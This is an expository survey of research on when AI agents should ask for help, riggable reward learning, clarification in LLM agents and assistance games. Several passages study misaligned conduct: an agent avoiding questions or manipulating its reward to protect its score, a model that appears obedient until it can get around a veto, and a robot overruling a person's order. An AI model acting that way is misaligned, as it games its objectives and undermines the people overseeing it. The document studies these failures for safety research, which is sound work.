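Real models will probably fall somewhere between the two columns. The designer should also include tasks in which the model could continue after a refusal or skip the approval step, because a model with a settled goal may look obedient until it has a way around the veto. A model that fits the game isn't always safer, since one that asks for approval less often when its confidence is high will fail to ask when it is confidently wrong. Software outside the model should therefore block any action that people can't undo until someone approves it, regardless of the model's estimate of its own reliability.

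## When an agent should ask for help

Software can hold back actions known to be irreversible, but an agent that works for months will also meet dangers that nobody listed in advance. It needs a policy for when to ask for help, and that policy must keep the number of questions within what people can answer. The off-switch game offers little guidance on this because it covers a single decision.

### Survival as a product

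In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied an agent that faces $T$ situations in a row. In each situation $x_t$, the agent either picks an action $y_t$ or queries a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding catastrophe in all $T$ situations is the product of these payoffs. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm, from a medical error to a crashed vehicle.

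An objective based on a product is much stricter than one based on a sum. In most learning theory, an agent can keep making mistakes as long as its average loss per step shrinks. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps, and each carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. Its average loss is only 0.0001 per step, but its chance of survival is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

The researchers therefore compare the agent's overall chance of survival with the mentor's. Writing $\pi^m$ for the mentor's policy, the agent's *regret* is

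$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t\big(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)\big) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t).$$

The goal is for both the expected regret and the share of steps with a query to approach zero as T grows. This is possible in principle because the agent can be more careful at every step when it knows the run will be long. But regret is measured against the mentor, so if the mentor causes a catastrophe in 5% of runs, an agent with zero regret does too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use the agent at all if no nearly safe mentor exists.

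The agent never observes the payoffs, since in reality people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it has to assume that an answer carries over to similar situations. The researchers call this *local generalisation*:

$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

If the agent in situation x does what the mentor would do in situation x′, its chance of survival changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

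### Why occasional questions can fail

Local generalisation isn't enough if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret of any agent whose query rate goes to zero approaches 1. In that worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe, even though the mentor never does. The result holds even if the situations are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

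The proof divides the line from 0 to 1 into f equal sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent choose in the others. The wrong action is harmless at a section's edges and has a risk of L/(2f) in the middle.

With L = 1, a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, the agent can settle at most 1,000 sections by asking. It has to guess in at least 9,000 and gets about half of them wrong, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of survival is then about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000.

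The number of sections has to lie between the number of queries and the number of steps. With a million sections, each mistake would carry so little risk that an agent that was wrong every time would still have at least a 61% chance of surviving.

### When the agent can become independent

The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of actions. Rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule brakes at 20 metres but not at 10.

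In standard online learning, which has no mentor and assumes that no mistake is catastrophic, even this class is too hard to learn if an adversary chooses the situations. The adversary can always present a distance in the range where the correct cut-off might still lie, and the agent can be wrong every time. Plaut and colleagues show that an agent with a mentor and local generalisation can learn at least some classes of this kind, but they leave the general case open. Their main guarantee therefore also requires either that no region of situations comes up much more often than it would under uniform sampling, or that the class has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter measure that limits the number of mistakes even against an adversary.

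The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. At each step it does the following:

1. With a small probability, it queries the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that would have acted differently.
2. It picks a candidate policy, favouring those with high weights, and looks up the action that this policy proposes.
3. It finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor took the same action. If even that one is too different, it asks the mentor. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

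Learning keeps the number of mistakes down to roughly Tε, where ε is a small number that the designer chooses. With n features, the third step sets the similarity threshold at $\varepsilon^{1/n}$, so no mistake adds more than $L\varepsilon^{1/n}$ to the risk. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

$$T\varepsilon \times L\varepsilon^{1/n} = L\,T^{-1/(2n+1)} \quad\text{for}\quad \varepsilon = T^{-2n/(2n+1)}.$$

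The share of steps with a query falls as $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$. Both go to zero, but very slowly when there are many features.

### Earning reward in an irreversible world

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may not be much use. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the model to an agent that also has to earn reward, in a world where its actions have permanent effects and there are no resets. In their "Heaven or Hell" example, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that can learn only by trying can't tell which is which before it acts.

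Many earlier guarantees avoid this problem by defining regret relative to a good policy that starts from the agent's current state. An agent in Hell then counts as a success because no policy could do better there. The 2025 paper instead starts the agent and the mentor in the same initial state and lets each follow its own path.

The proof builds the agent in three stages. It starts with a standard learner that sees the right answer after every step. If this learner makes at most d mistakes, a version that sees the answer on a random tenth of steps makes at most 10d on average. The third stage adds the rule of asking in unfamiliar situations, which limits the harm each mistake can do.

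The last stage uses the same algorithm. Because the agent never observes payoffs, its guarantee holds at once for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. The researchers can therefore use payoffs that represent the probabilities of moving from one state to another to show that the agent's total reward stays close to the mentor's. The average shortfall per step and the query rate both go to zero, even when the agent never sees the same state twice.

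The new analysis also improves the guaranteed query rate, from $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$ to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. The table shows how many times longer a run must be for the guaranteed rate to halve, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Number of features | 2024 algorithm | 2025 algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 16 |
| 3 | 16,384 | 256 |
| 10 | 4.4 trillion | 4.2 million |

These are worst-case bounds, so a real agent could become independent much sooner. But with ten features, the theory gives almost no guarantee about how often the agent will ask for help within any realistic period.

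The measure of similarity is another weak point. In an example from the 2025 paper, an X-ray shows a spot 3 mm wide, and the agent has advice only about a spot of 3.1 mm. The advice should carry over unless the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, in which case the measure has to treat the two X-rays as different. The agent doesn't need to know how the features work, but it does need a reliable way to recognise unfamiliar situations. Without one, it will act alone when it should have asked for help.

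### The Bayesian alternative

The agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) holds a probability distribution over models of the world and plans for the worst case among the more probable ones, much as a pessimistic rule does with reward models. It can also let a mentor choose its action at a given step.

Suppose a familiar route is worth 5. A new route is worth 10 under one model, which has a probability of 90%, and −100 under another, which has a probability of 10%. An agent that considers only the more likely model takes the new route. A more pessimistic agent considers both and stays on the familiar one. If the mentor then takes the new route safely, the second model becomes less likely, and the pessimistic agent may eventually take the new route too.

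Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids causing unprecedented events, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. The designer doesn't have to define which events are bad. The agent also does at least as well as the mentor in the long run, so its pessimism doesn't stop it from acting. However, the guarantee doesn't cover harmful events that have happened before.

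| | Asking when a situation is unfamiliar | Pessimistic Bayesian agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent has to start with | A learnable class containing the mentor's policy, and a measure of similarity | A prior that includes the true model of the world or a good approximation |
| What leads it to the mentor | No similar situation in which the mentor took the proposed action | Poor prospects under the plausible models |
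| How it compares with the mentor | Each follows its own path from the same start | Both continue from where the agent is now |

The assumption about the prior is demanding, because an agent can become very confident in one of its hypotheses even when all of them are wrong. Plaut and colleagues avoided Bayesian methods mainly because the calculations are intractable in complex worlds, and Cohen and Hutter agree that their agent is practical only with very simple models.

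But the 2024 algorithm isn't practical either. It has to track a finite set of policies that approximates the whole class, and the bound on the size of this set is $(41/\varepsilon)^d$ for a class of VC dimension d. With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 10³⁶ policies. A designer can still use the algorithm's third step today, because it works with any learner and any tool for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

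### An agent with a reason not to ask

A mentor's answer is useful evidence if it tells the agent about something already fixed. But *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) showed that an agent may avoid asking if the answer itself decides what the agent will be rewarded for.

In one example, the agent is a child who asks its parents whether to become a banker or a doctor. It moves around a small grid with money one square to the north and a stethoscope one square to the south. The money is worth 10 if the agent should be a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 if it should be a doctor, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The answer from the first parent it asks determines its reward function. Until it asks, its reward is an equal mixture of the banker and doctor reward functions.

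Suppose the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor". If it asks its father, who is nearer, it needs three steps in all and earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If it goes straight for the money without asking, it expects to earn 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. It therefore takes the money, although it earns −0.1 when judged by the answer it knows its parents would have given.

The table compares this agent with a repaired version. The true reward depends on what the mother would say.

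| What the agent knows | What the ordinary agent does | Reward it expects | True reward | True reward of the repaired agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both would say "doctor" | takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mother would say "banker", father "doctor" | asks its mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | asks its father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

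In the second row, the agent asks a question even though it already knows the answer, because it can't rely on the banker's reward until its mother has given that answer. It also chooses its own goal by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*, meaning that the agent's actions can change which reward function it expects to end up with.

An agent can still manipulate a process that it can't rig. In another example, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide which side it plays and should try to win for. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it earns a point when its opponent wins. Each reward function remains equally likely, so the process isn't riggable, but the agent reverses the reward because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

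The fix is to define the reward by what people would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. In the grid, the default is to walk straight to the mother. The agent can still ask its father, but asking him no longer changes what it should do. Armstrong and colleagues compare this with telling an agent to maximise the reward that somebody would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent would gain nothing by writing its own message in the envelope.

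This removes the incentive to avoid the question, but somebody has to choose the default policy and define what counts as asking before the agent starts. It also limits later correction. The researchers think that if people can modify the learning process while the agent is running, it will almost certainly be riggable.

Training could accidentally give a language-model agent the same incentive. Suppose a grader checks a program only against the requirements the user has stated by the end of the conversation. A question that brings out another requirement makes it harder for the program to pass, so the agent learns not to ask. Grading the program against everything the user wanted, whether or not the agent asked about it, removes this incentive.

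### Training a model to ask useful questions

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) scored questions against a fixed goal of this kind. They worked with τ-Bench, a test in which an agent uses software tools to help a simulated customer. After each tool call, a separate language model, the clarifier, reads the conversation and decides whether to ask the customer something.

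Its training reward measures how much an exchange helps a model predict the customer's full goal G*, which is hidden from the agent. If x is the conversation so far, Q the question, A the answer and L the length of the goal in tokens (pieces of words), the reward is

$$\frac{1}{L}\Big[\log P(G^* \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G^* \mid x)\Big].$$

After 200 training steps, the clarifier's average reward was 0.15, which means that each token of the goal became about 16% more likely. Asking nothing earns zero, and a distracting question can earn a negative reward. The simulated customer revealed details only in response to specific questions, so that the clarifier could not earn the reward with vague ones.

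Deng and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter clarifier on retail tasks and tested it on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Across five agents, the average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task. The next table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter agent.

| Clarifier | Success | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained | 14.9% | 4.2 |
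| Trained on a language model's ratings of its questions | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Trained on information gain | 17.8% | 1.3 |
| None, but the customer states the full goal at the start | 18% | 0 |

Asking questions that looked good to a judge made the agent perform worse. In another test, success peaked at a moderate limit on the number of questions, then levelled off or fell as the limit rose. Deng and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant text distracting the agent. Even with the full goal, the agent failed at 82% of the tasks (last row of the table), so clarification could achieve little here, and most failures had causes other than an incomplete goal.

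The gains are modest, and real customers are less consistent than simulated ones. For safety, a bigger concern is that the clarifier steps in only after a tool call, which is too late if that call deleted something. Its reward also measures information about the goal without accounting for the stakes, so a question about gift wrapping can earn as much as one about closing an account.

### Prompting a model to report what is unclear

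*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) presents a prompting method that needs no training. An agent that reports only one confidence score may give a low score because the task is hard or because the request is vague, but it should ask a question only when the request is vague. Matsnev's prompt makes the agent report these two kinds of uncertainty separately. Before choosing an action, the agent rates the request from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (critical details missing), and it must ask for clarification if the rating is 0.5 or higher.

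For the test, Matsnev removed details from half of the shopping and simulated household tasks. For example, one task became "put a mug somewhere", without a specific location. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of the agent's questions that concerned vague tasks (precision) with the share of vague tasks on which it asked (recall).

| Model | Shopping, one score | Shopping, separate scores | Household, one score | Household, separate scores |
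|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.72 |

Separate scores helped in nine of the ten comparisons, but the new method clearly beat the F1 score of an agent that asks every time in only three of ten cases. When half the tasks are vague, asking every time gives a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. On average, the new method classified 68% of the household tasks correctly, which is useful, but only 49% of the shopping tasks, which is no better than chance.

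The threshold matters too, and the best value differed between models. When Matsnev raised it to 0.75, GPT-5.1 asked about fewer than 4% of the vague household tasks, compared with 48% at the usual setting. GPT-5.1 was also overconfident about its actions on every benchmark and with every prompt.

Average success across all models and benchmarks was 28.6% with one score and 27.0% with separate scores. Matsnev thinks the extra instructions use up reasoning the agent needs for the task. With about 100 tasks per combination, an average difference this small could be due to chance, but some individual drops were large. DeepSeek's success on the household tasks, half of which had missing details, fell from 54% to 23%. Matsnev concludes that developers should train models to recognise vague requests instead of relying on prompts.

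### How often a deployed agent asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides evidence from real users. It covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and, separately, about a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models.

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. People also interrupted it more on harder tasks, but their interruptions rose less steeply than its questions. The study's summary, as reposted by the investment society CFA UK, uses "more than twice as often" to compare the agent's questions with people's interruptions on the most complex tasks.

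This pattern suggests that the model has some sense of when it is unsure. But it doesn't show that the model asked at the right moments, and Anthropic warns that some questions may have been unnecessary and that product features may have prompted others. Claude also classified the data, including the reasons for each stop. The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It stopped less often to clarify a vague request (13%) or get approval for an action (11%). People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), which suggests that the agent sometimes should have asked and didn't.

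Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop checking every step and watch for problems instead. That works fairly well for code, which people can test and undo, but it offers less protection when people can't see a problem until it has caused damage.

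### Questions that nobody reads

Asking before every action makes an agent safer only if people read the requests. In August, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that making people click "OK" every few steps clearly won't lead to safe behaviour. He prefers Claude Code's auto mode, which avoids the constant prompts, but notes that it would still have failed to stop the action in 11% of cases.

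*The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, puts the approval rate for permission prompts at 93%, a figure that does not appear in Anthropic's February study. A high rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the prompts. If 99% of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user approves 99% of them, and a user who clicks without looking approves about as many. The designer can distinguish the two by planting a few harmful requests in a test environment and counting how many of them users refuse.

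People should find it easier to take each request seriously when an agent makes fewer of them. In Anthropic's sample of customers' agents, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that needed approval only for irreversible actions would make about two requests in a 250-action job, instead of 250. Claude classified the actions from limited context, so a designer should check the classifications before relying on them, and should also require approval for actions that are reversible in theory but hard to undo.

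Before asking a clarifying question, an agent can compare what it would do under each likely answer. If it would do the same thing every time, the question wastes the user's attention. But if one answer would make the planned action harmful, the agent should ask even when it thinks that answer is unlikely. Designers can check whether the agent asks too much by counting how often answers change what it does, and whether it asks too little by tracing failures back to details the user could have supplied.

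The designer also needs to check separately whether the agent avoids questions to protect its score. One way is to give the agent pairs of equally vague tasks, where the likely answer to a question would make one task easier and the other harder. If the agent asks mainly when it expects the answer to make the task easier, it is protecting its score.

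## Working out a person's goal while acting with them

An agent can learn what a person wants without asking, by working alongside them. It can watch what they do, help with the parts of the task it is fairly sure about, and change its approach when they undo its work. Researchers study this as an *assistance game*, in which a human and an agent share one reward that only the human knows. The off-switch game is an assistance game with a single decision, but most real tasks involve many decisions.

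### The rules of the game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the standard definition. The game has these parts:

- a set of states, with a rule $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ for how likely each next state is, given the human's action and the robot's
- a set Θ of possible goals θ, and a reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ that depends on the goal
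- a starting distribution $P_0(s_0, \theta)$, which both players know, and a discount factor γ

Chance draws the first state and the goal, and only the human sees the goal. At each step both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. They share one payoff, so the best pair of policies maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; \theta)\Big].$$

The robot's policy can depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards, so the robot has to work out θ from what the human does. Let b(θ) be its current belief, and let $\pi^H(a \mid s, \theta)$ be the probability that a human with goal θ would take action a. After seeing action a, the robot's new belief is

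$$b'(\theta) = \frac{\pi^H(a \mid s, \theta)\,b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \pi^H(a \mid s, \theta')\,b(\theta')}.$$

The function $\pi^H$ is the robot's *human model*. If it is wrong, the robot will draw the wrong conclusions from everything it sees.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) gives an example of a single update. A person adds a block to a stack of two, then a robot adds another. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

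Suppose the robot starts with a 20% belief in the wide shape. Its human model assumes that she acts as if she were alone and chooses at random between equally good moves. To build the wide shape she must place her block at the side, but for the tall shape either move is fine. When she places it at the side, the robot's belief in the wide shape becomes

$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

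The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts its own block on top. If she wanted the wide shape, she can't get it. Putting her block on top instead would have made the robot certain that she wanted the tall shape, and it would have completed that. When the robot's starting belief that she wants the wide shape is b, her best signal raises it only to 2b/(1 + b), so she can't get the wide shape if b is below 1/3.

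Finding the best pair of policies takes a lot of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the game is equivalent to a planning problem for one player who can't see θ, and that the robot needs to remember only the current state and its belief about θ. But this player must choose a human action for every possible goal at once. With three actions and ten goals, that is 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations per step. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) used the fact that the human has full information to reduce the computation by an exponential factor. Their method also works for humans who are not fully rational.

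### Why learning first and acting later does worse

In a simpler design, the robot fits a reward to a person's demonstrations and then maximises it. This usually assumes that the person does the task as well as she can on her own, but doing so is often a poor way to teach the robot.

In another example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.51 and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the person acts as an expert working alone would, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is above 0.5, with an average of 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her items are worth 1, and a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own items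 are worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

The best pair of policies uses this signal when θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Averaged over all values of θ, the signal raises the total only from 69 to about 69.3, because people with strong preferences reveal them anyway. Still, the example proves that expert demonstrations are not always the best way to teach, even when the robot expects them. The person teaches because she also benefits from the result, even though the reward has no term for teaching.

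The two designs also differ in how the robot acts. Once a separate learning phase ends, the robot gets no more evidence, so it does best by treating the average of its possible reward functions as certain, as in the earlier proof about expected reward. In an assistance game it expects to learn more, so it can begin with work that suits every likely goal and leave the rest until it knows enough. Shah, Freire and colleagues showed in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that such an assistant can satisfy people's preferences better than one that learns a reward first. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) adds that an assistant that learns while helping can reduce the uncertainty that matters for its decisions, including uncertainty about people's biases as well as their goals.

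### AssistanceZero

Early experiments were small, and until recently no assistance game had more than about 20 possible goals. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), an assistant trained together with a simulated person learned to collect the kind of object she wanted, and in one experiment it ended up earning nearly all of their joint reward.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistance game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house together in a version of Minecraft, following a plan that only the person can see. The grid has 11 × 10 × 10 locations and ten block types, counting air. Placing or breaking a block earns 1 point if it brings the building closer to the plan and loses 1 if it takes it further away. The plans come from houses people designed in an earlier study, and the researchers set some aside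 for testing. The assistant can do some of the work, such as digging a foundation, with little knowledge of the plan, but it needs to know much more to add the final decorations.

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It could build a house from a known plan, but when the plan was hidden it learned to do almost nothing. They think the reward was too noisy, because it also depended on the human's actions and even a sensible guess could lose a point. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped a little, but they warn that this could give it a reason to stop the person from acting so that it can do the work itself.

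Their own algorithm extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search needs to know the reward and the next state, and here both depend on things the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero therefore trains the network to predict them:

1. For each location, the network gives a probability for every block type in the finished house. It also predicts the person's next action.
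2. The search tries out assistant actions. For each one, it draws a human action from the predictions, adds both to the history, and updates its prediction of the house. It can therefore take account of what the assistant would learn from the person's reply.
3. The search scores each pair of actions by the average reward over the houses it considers possible:

$$\hat R(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_\theta R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\,\hat p(\theta \mid h'),$$

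where h is the history before the two actions and h′ the history after them.

4. After each batch of games, training moves the predictions towards the real plans and the real human actions, and moves the assistant's policy towards the actions that the search preferred.

For example, if the network gives a 70% chance that an empty location should hold stone, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. If the chance is 40%, placing stone is worth −0.2 points, so waiting is better for the assistant.

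The table gives averages over 1,000 test games with a simulated person who imitates human players.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

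The last row shows that the advantage does not come from extra computation at test time. A version without memory built nothing useful, so memory is essential.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared AssistanceZero with assistants trained the way companies train language models. They trained one network to predict the next building action without seeing the plan, much as a code-completion tool predicts the next line, then fine-tuned it on recordings of an expert human assistant. With a more realistic simulated person, the network saved her four or five actions out of 245 and built 2% to 3% of the house, both before and after fine-tuning. AssistanceZero saved her 66 actions and built 26%. The researchers did not include reinforcement learning from human feedback, because people would find it hard to judge single actions such as a step to the left.

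In the final test, 16 people each built a house five times. After a practice round, they built once alone, once with the fine-tuned assistant, once with AssistanceZero and once with an expert human, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Participants liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

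This is the best evidence so far that assistance games can work beyond toy problems, but the study was small and the goals were unusually clear. Each person had a fixed house plan on the screen, and the assistant had trained on houses of that kind. The experiment did not test how well the assistant helps people who change their minds or who want something unlike anything it trained on.

### A guarantee and a hardness result

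Neither AssistanceZero nor earlier methods could guarantee good results. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) gave the first guarantees for efficient learning algorithms, in a simpler game that repeats for T rounds. In each round, the human sees her current preference $\theta^{(t)}$ and acts. The assistant sees her action, responds, and observes the reward, which is between 0 and 1. The two start with no shared language, so her actions must both earn reward and carry information.

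The researchers compare the total reward with a fraction α of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned:

$$\alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta^{(t)}\big) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}; \theta^{(t)}\big).$$

With ten preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ pairs of policies, too many to try. But the assistant's policy works like a menu, since it fixes one response to each human action and the human picks the action whose response suits her best. A new item adds less to a menu that is already good. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this property, called submodularity, to get efficient algorithms with α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The shortfall over $T$ rounds grows at most as fast as $T^{3/4}$, ignoring logarithms, so halving the guaranteed shortfall per round takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree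 beforehand on a code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies, the rate improves to $T^{1/2}$, and halving it takes four times as many rounds.

They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction above 63% unless the problem classes RP and NP are the same, and most computer scientists believe they are different. If the best pair would earn 0.9 per round, the guarantee approaches only 0.57. This is a worst case, and a typical game may be much easier.

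The bigger limitation is that the human must also follow an algorithm, which repeatedly recomputes a plan for both players but rarely changes it. The proof also requires the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before play starts, so it doesn't cover an assistant whose earlier actions have changed what the person wants. The researchers prove that learning has fundamental limits when preferences can react to earlier rounds.

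### Settling the goal in one step

The one-round method of Lazarski and Fisac solves the block problem by changing the robot's model of the human. The robot models the person as someone who knows that a simpler, slightly unpredictable robot is watching her, and who picks the move that will lead that robot to respond well. If she wants the tall shape, placing a block on top makes that obvious and loses nothing, so she has no reason to place it at the side. A block at the side therefore means that she wants the wide shape, and the probability the robot assigns to that shape rises to 1 instead of 1/3.

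Lazarski and Fisac prove that this reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies if each goal has its own signals and signalling never lowers the reward. The computation is then about as easy as planning with a known goal. But giving each goal its own signals requires at least as many human actions as goals. The Minecraft game has about 20,000 actions and 10⁴⁰⁰ goals, so no single action could determine the plan there. Lazarski and Fisac tested the method only in their block example, without human participants.

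Real people may not signal as the robot expects. The table gives the average score in the block example when 20% of people want the wide shape.

| | She acts as if alone | She signals her goal |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that takes her moves literally | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Robot that expects signals | 1.2 | 2.0 |

If she wants the tall shape but places her block at the side by chance, the second robot wrongly concludes that she wants the wide one. The second robot does better than the literal robot only if people who want the tall shape make this move less than a quarter of the time. Lazarski and Fisac answer this objection by saying that the second robot responds more to what people do, however accurate its model is. That is true in the example, because a person who learns the signals can always get the shape she wants, while some people can't with the literal robot.

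### What behaviour cannot reveal

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a robot can't tell what a person wants without further assumptions, even if it has watched her long enough to predict everything she does. The paper describes a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. The robot sees only the behaviour p(R), and for any reward there is a planner that produces exactly that behaviour.

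Suppose Alice loses every chess game against her nephew. She may want to win and play badly, or she may want to lose and play well. Armstrong and Mindermann list three explanations that fit any behaviour perfectly:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Makes the observed moves whatever the reward |
| 1 for every move she makes, 0 for others | Picks the move with the highest reward |
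| −1 for every move she makes, 0 for others | Picks the move with the lowest reward |

Choosing the simplest theory, as scientists normally do when several fit equally well, doesn't help here. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce Alice's behaviour, and these three contain almost nothing else, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. A sensible account of her biases would be much longer. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner minimise it instead of maximising it also adds almost no length, so we can't use simplicity to tell what she wants from its exact opposite.

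The argument about signs is a proof, provided that length is measured in a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, and support this with evidence that people's judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that don't come from observation. A designer could build in a few of these assumptions. They mention one method that starts with a nearly rational person and adjusts the planner to fit her behaviour. Another treats biases as sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited time. They doubt that this second method is workable, and it also assumes that people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

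A more practical reply is to collect behaviour from people whose goals are already known. Laidlaw and colleagues did this by giving players a plan and recording how they built it. The robot can then learn the planner directly, provided that the players really tried to follow the plan and that people pursue their own goals in much the same way. Asking people what they want also helps, but a statement is behaviour too, and the robot has to assume that it is usually sincere. Goal inference is therefore still possible despite the theorem, but the robot's conclusions depend on assumptions that it can't check by watching people, however long it watches.

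### When disobedience helps

A robot's wrong model of a person does the most damage when the robot uses it to overrule them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants. If its model of the person is perfect, the second robot can always do better.

Suppose Alice's orders name the better of two roads 80% of the time, and her mistakes are independent. She has ordered the coast road three times and now orders the motorway. If both roads were equally likely to be better at the start, the odds in favour of the coast road are

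$$\frac{0.8^3 \times 0.2}{0.2^3 \times 0.8} = 16,$$

so the robot is 94% sure that she has made a mistake and takes the coast road. But if she chose the motorway because it is snowing, and the robot's model has no place for snow, the robot is wrong to overrule her.

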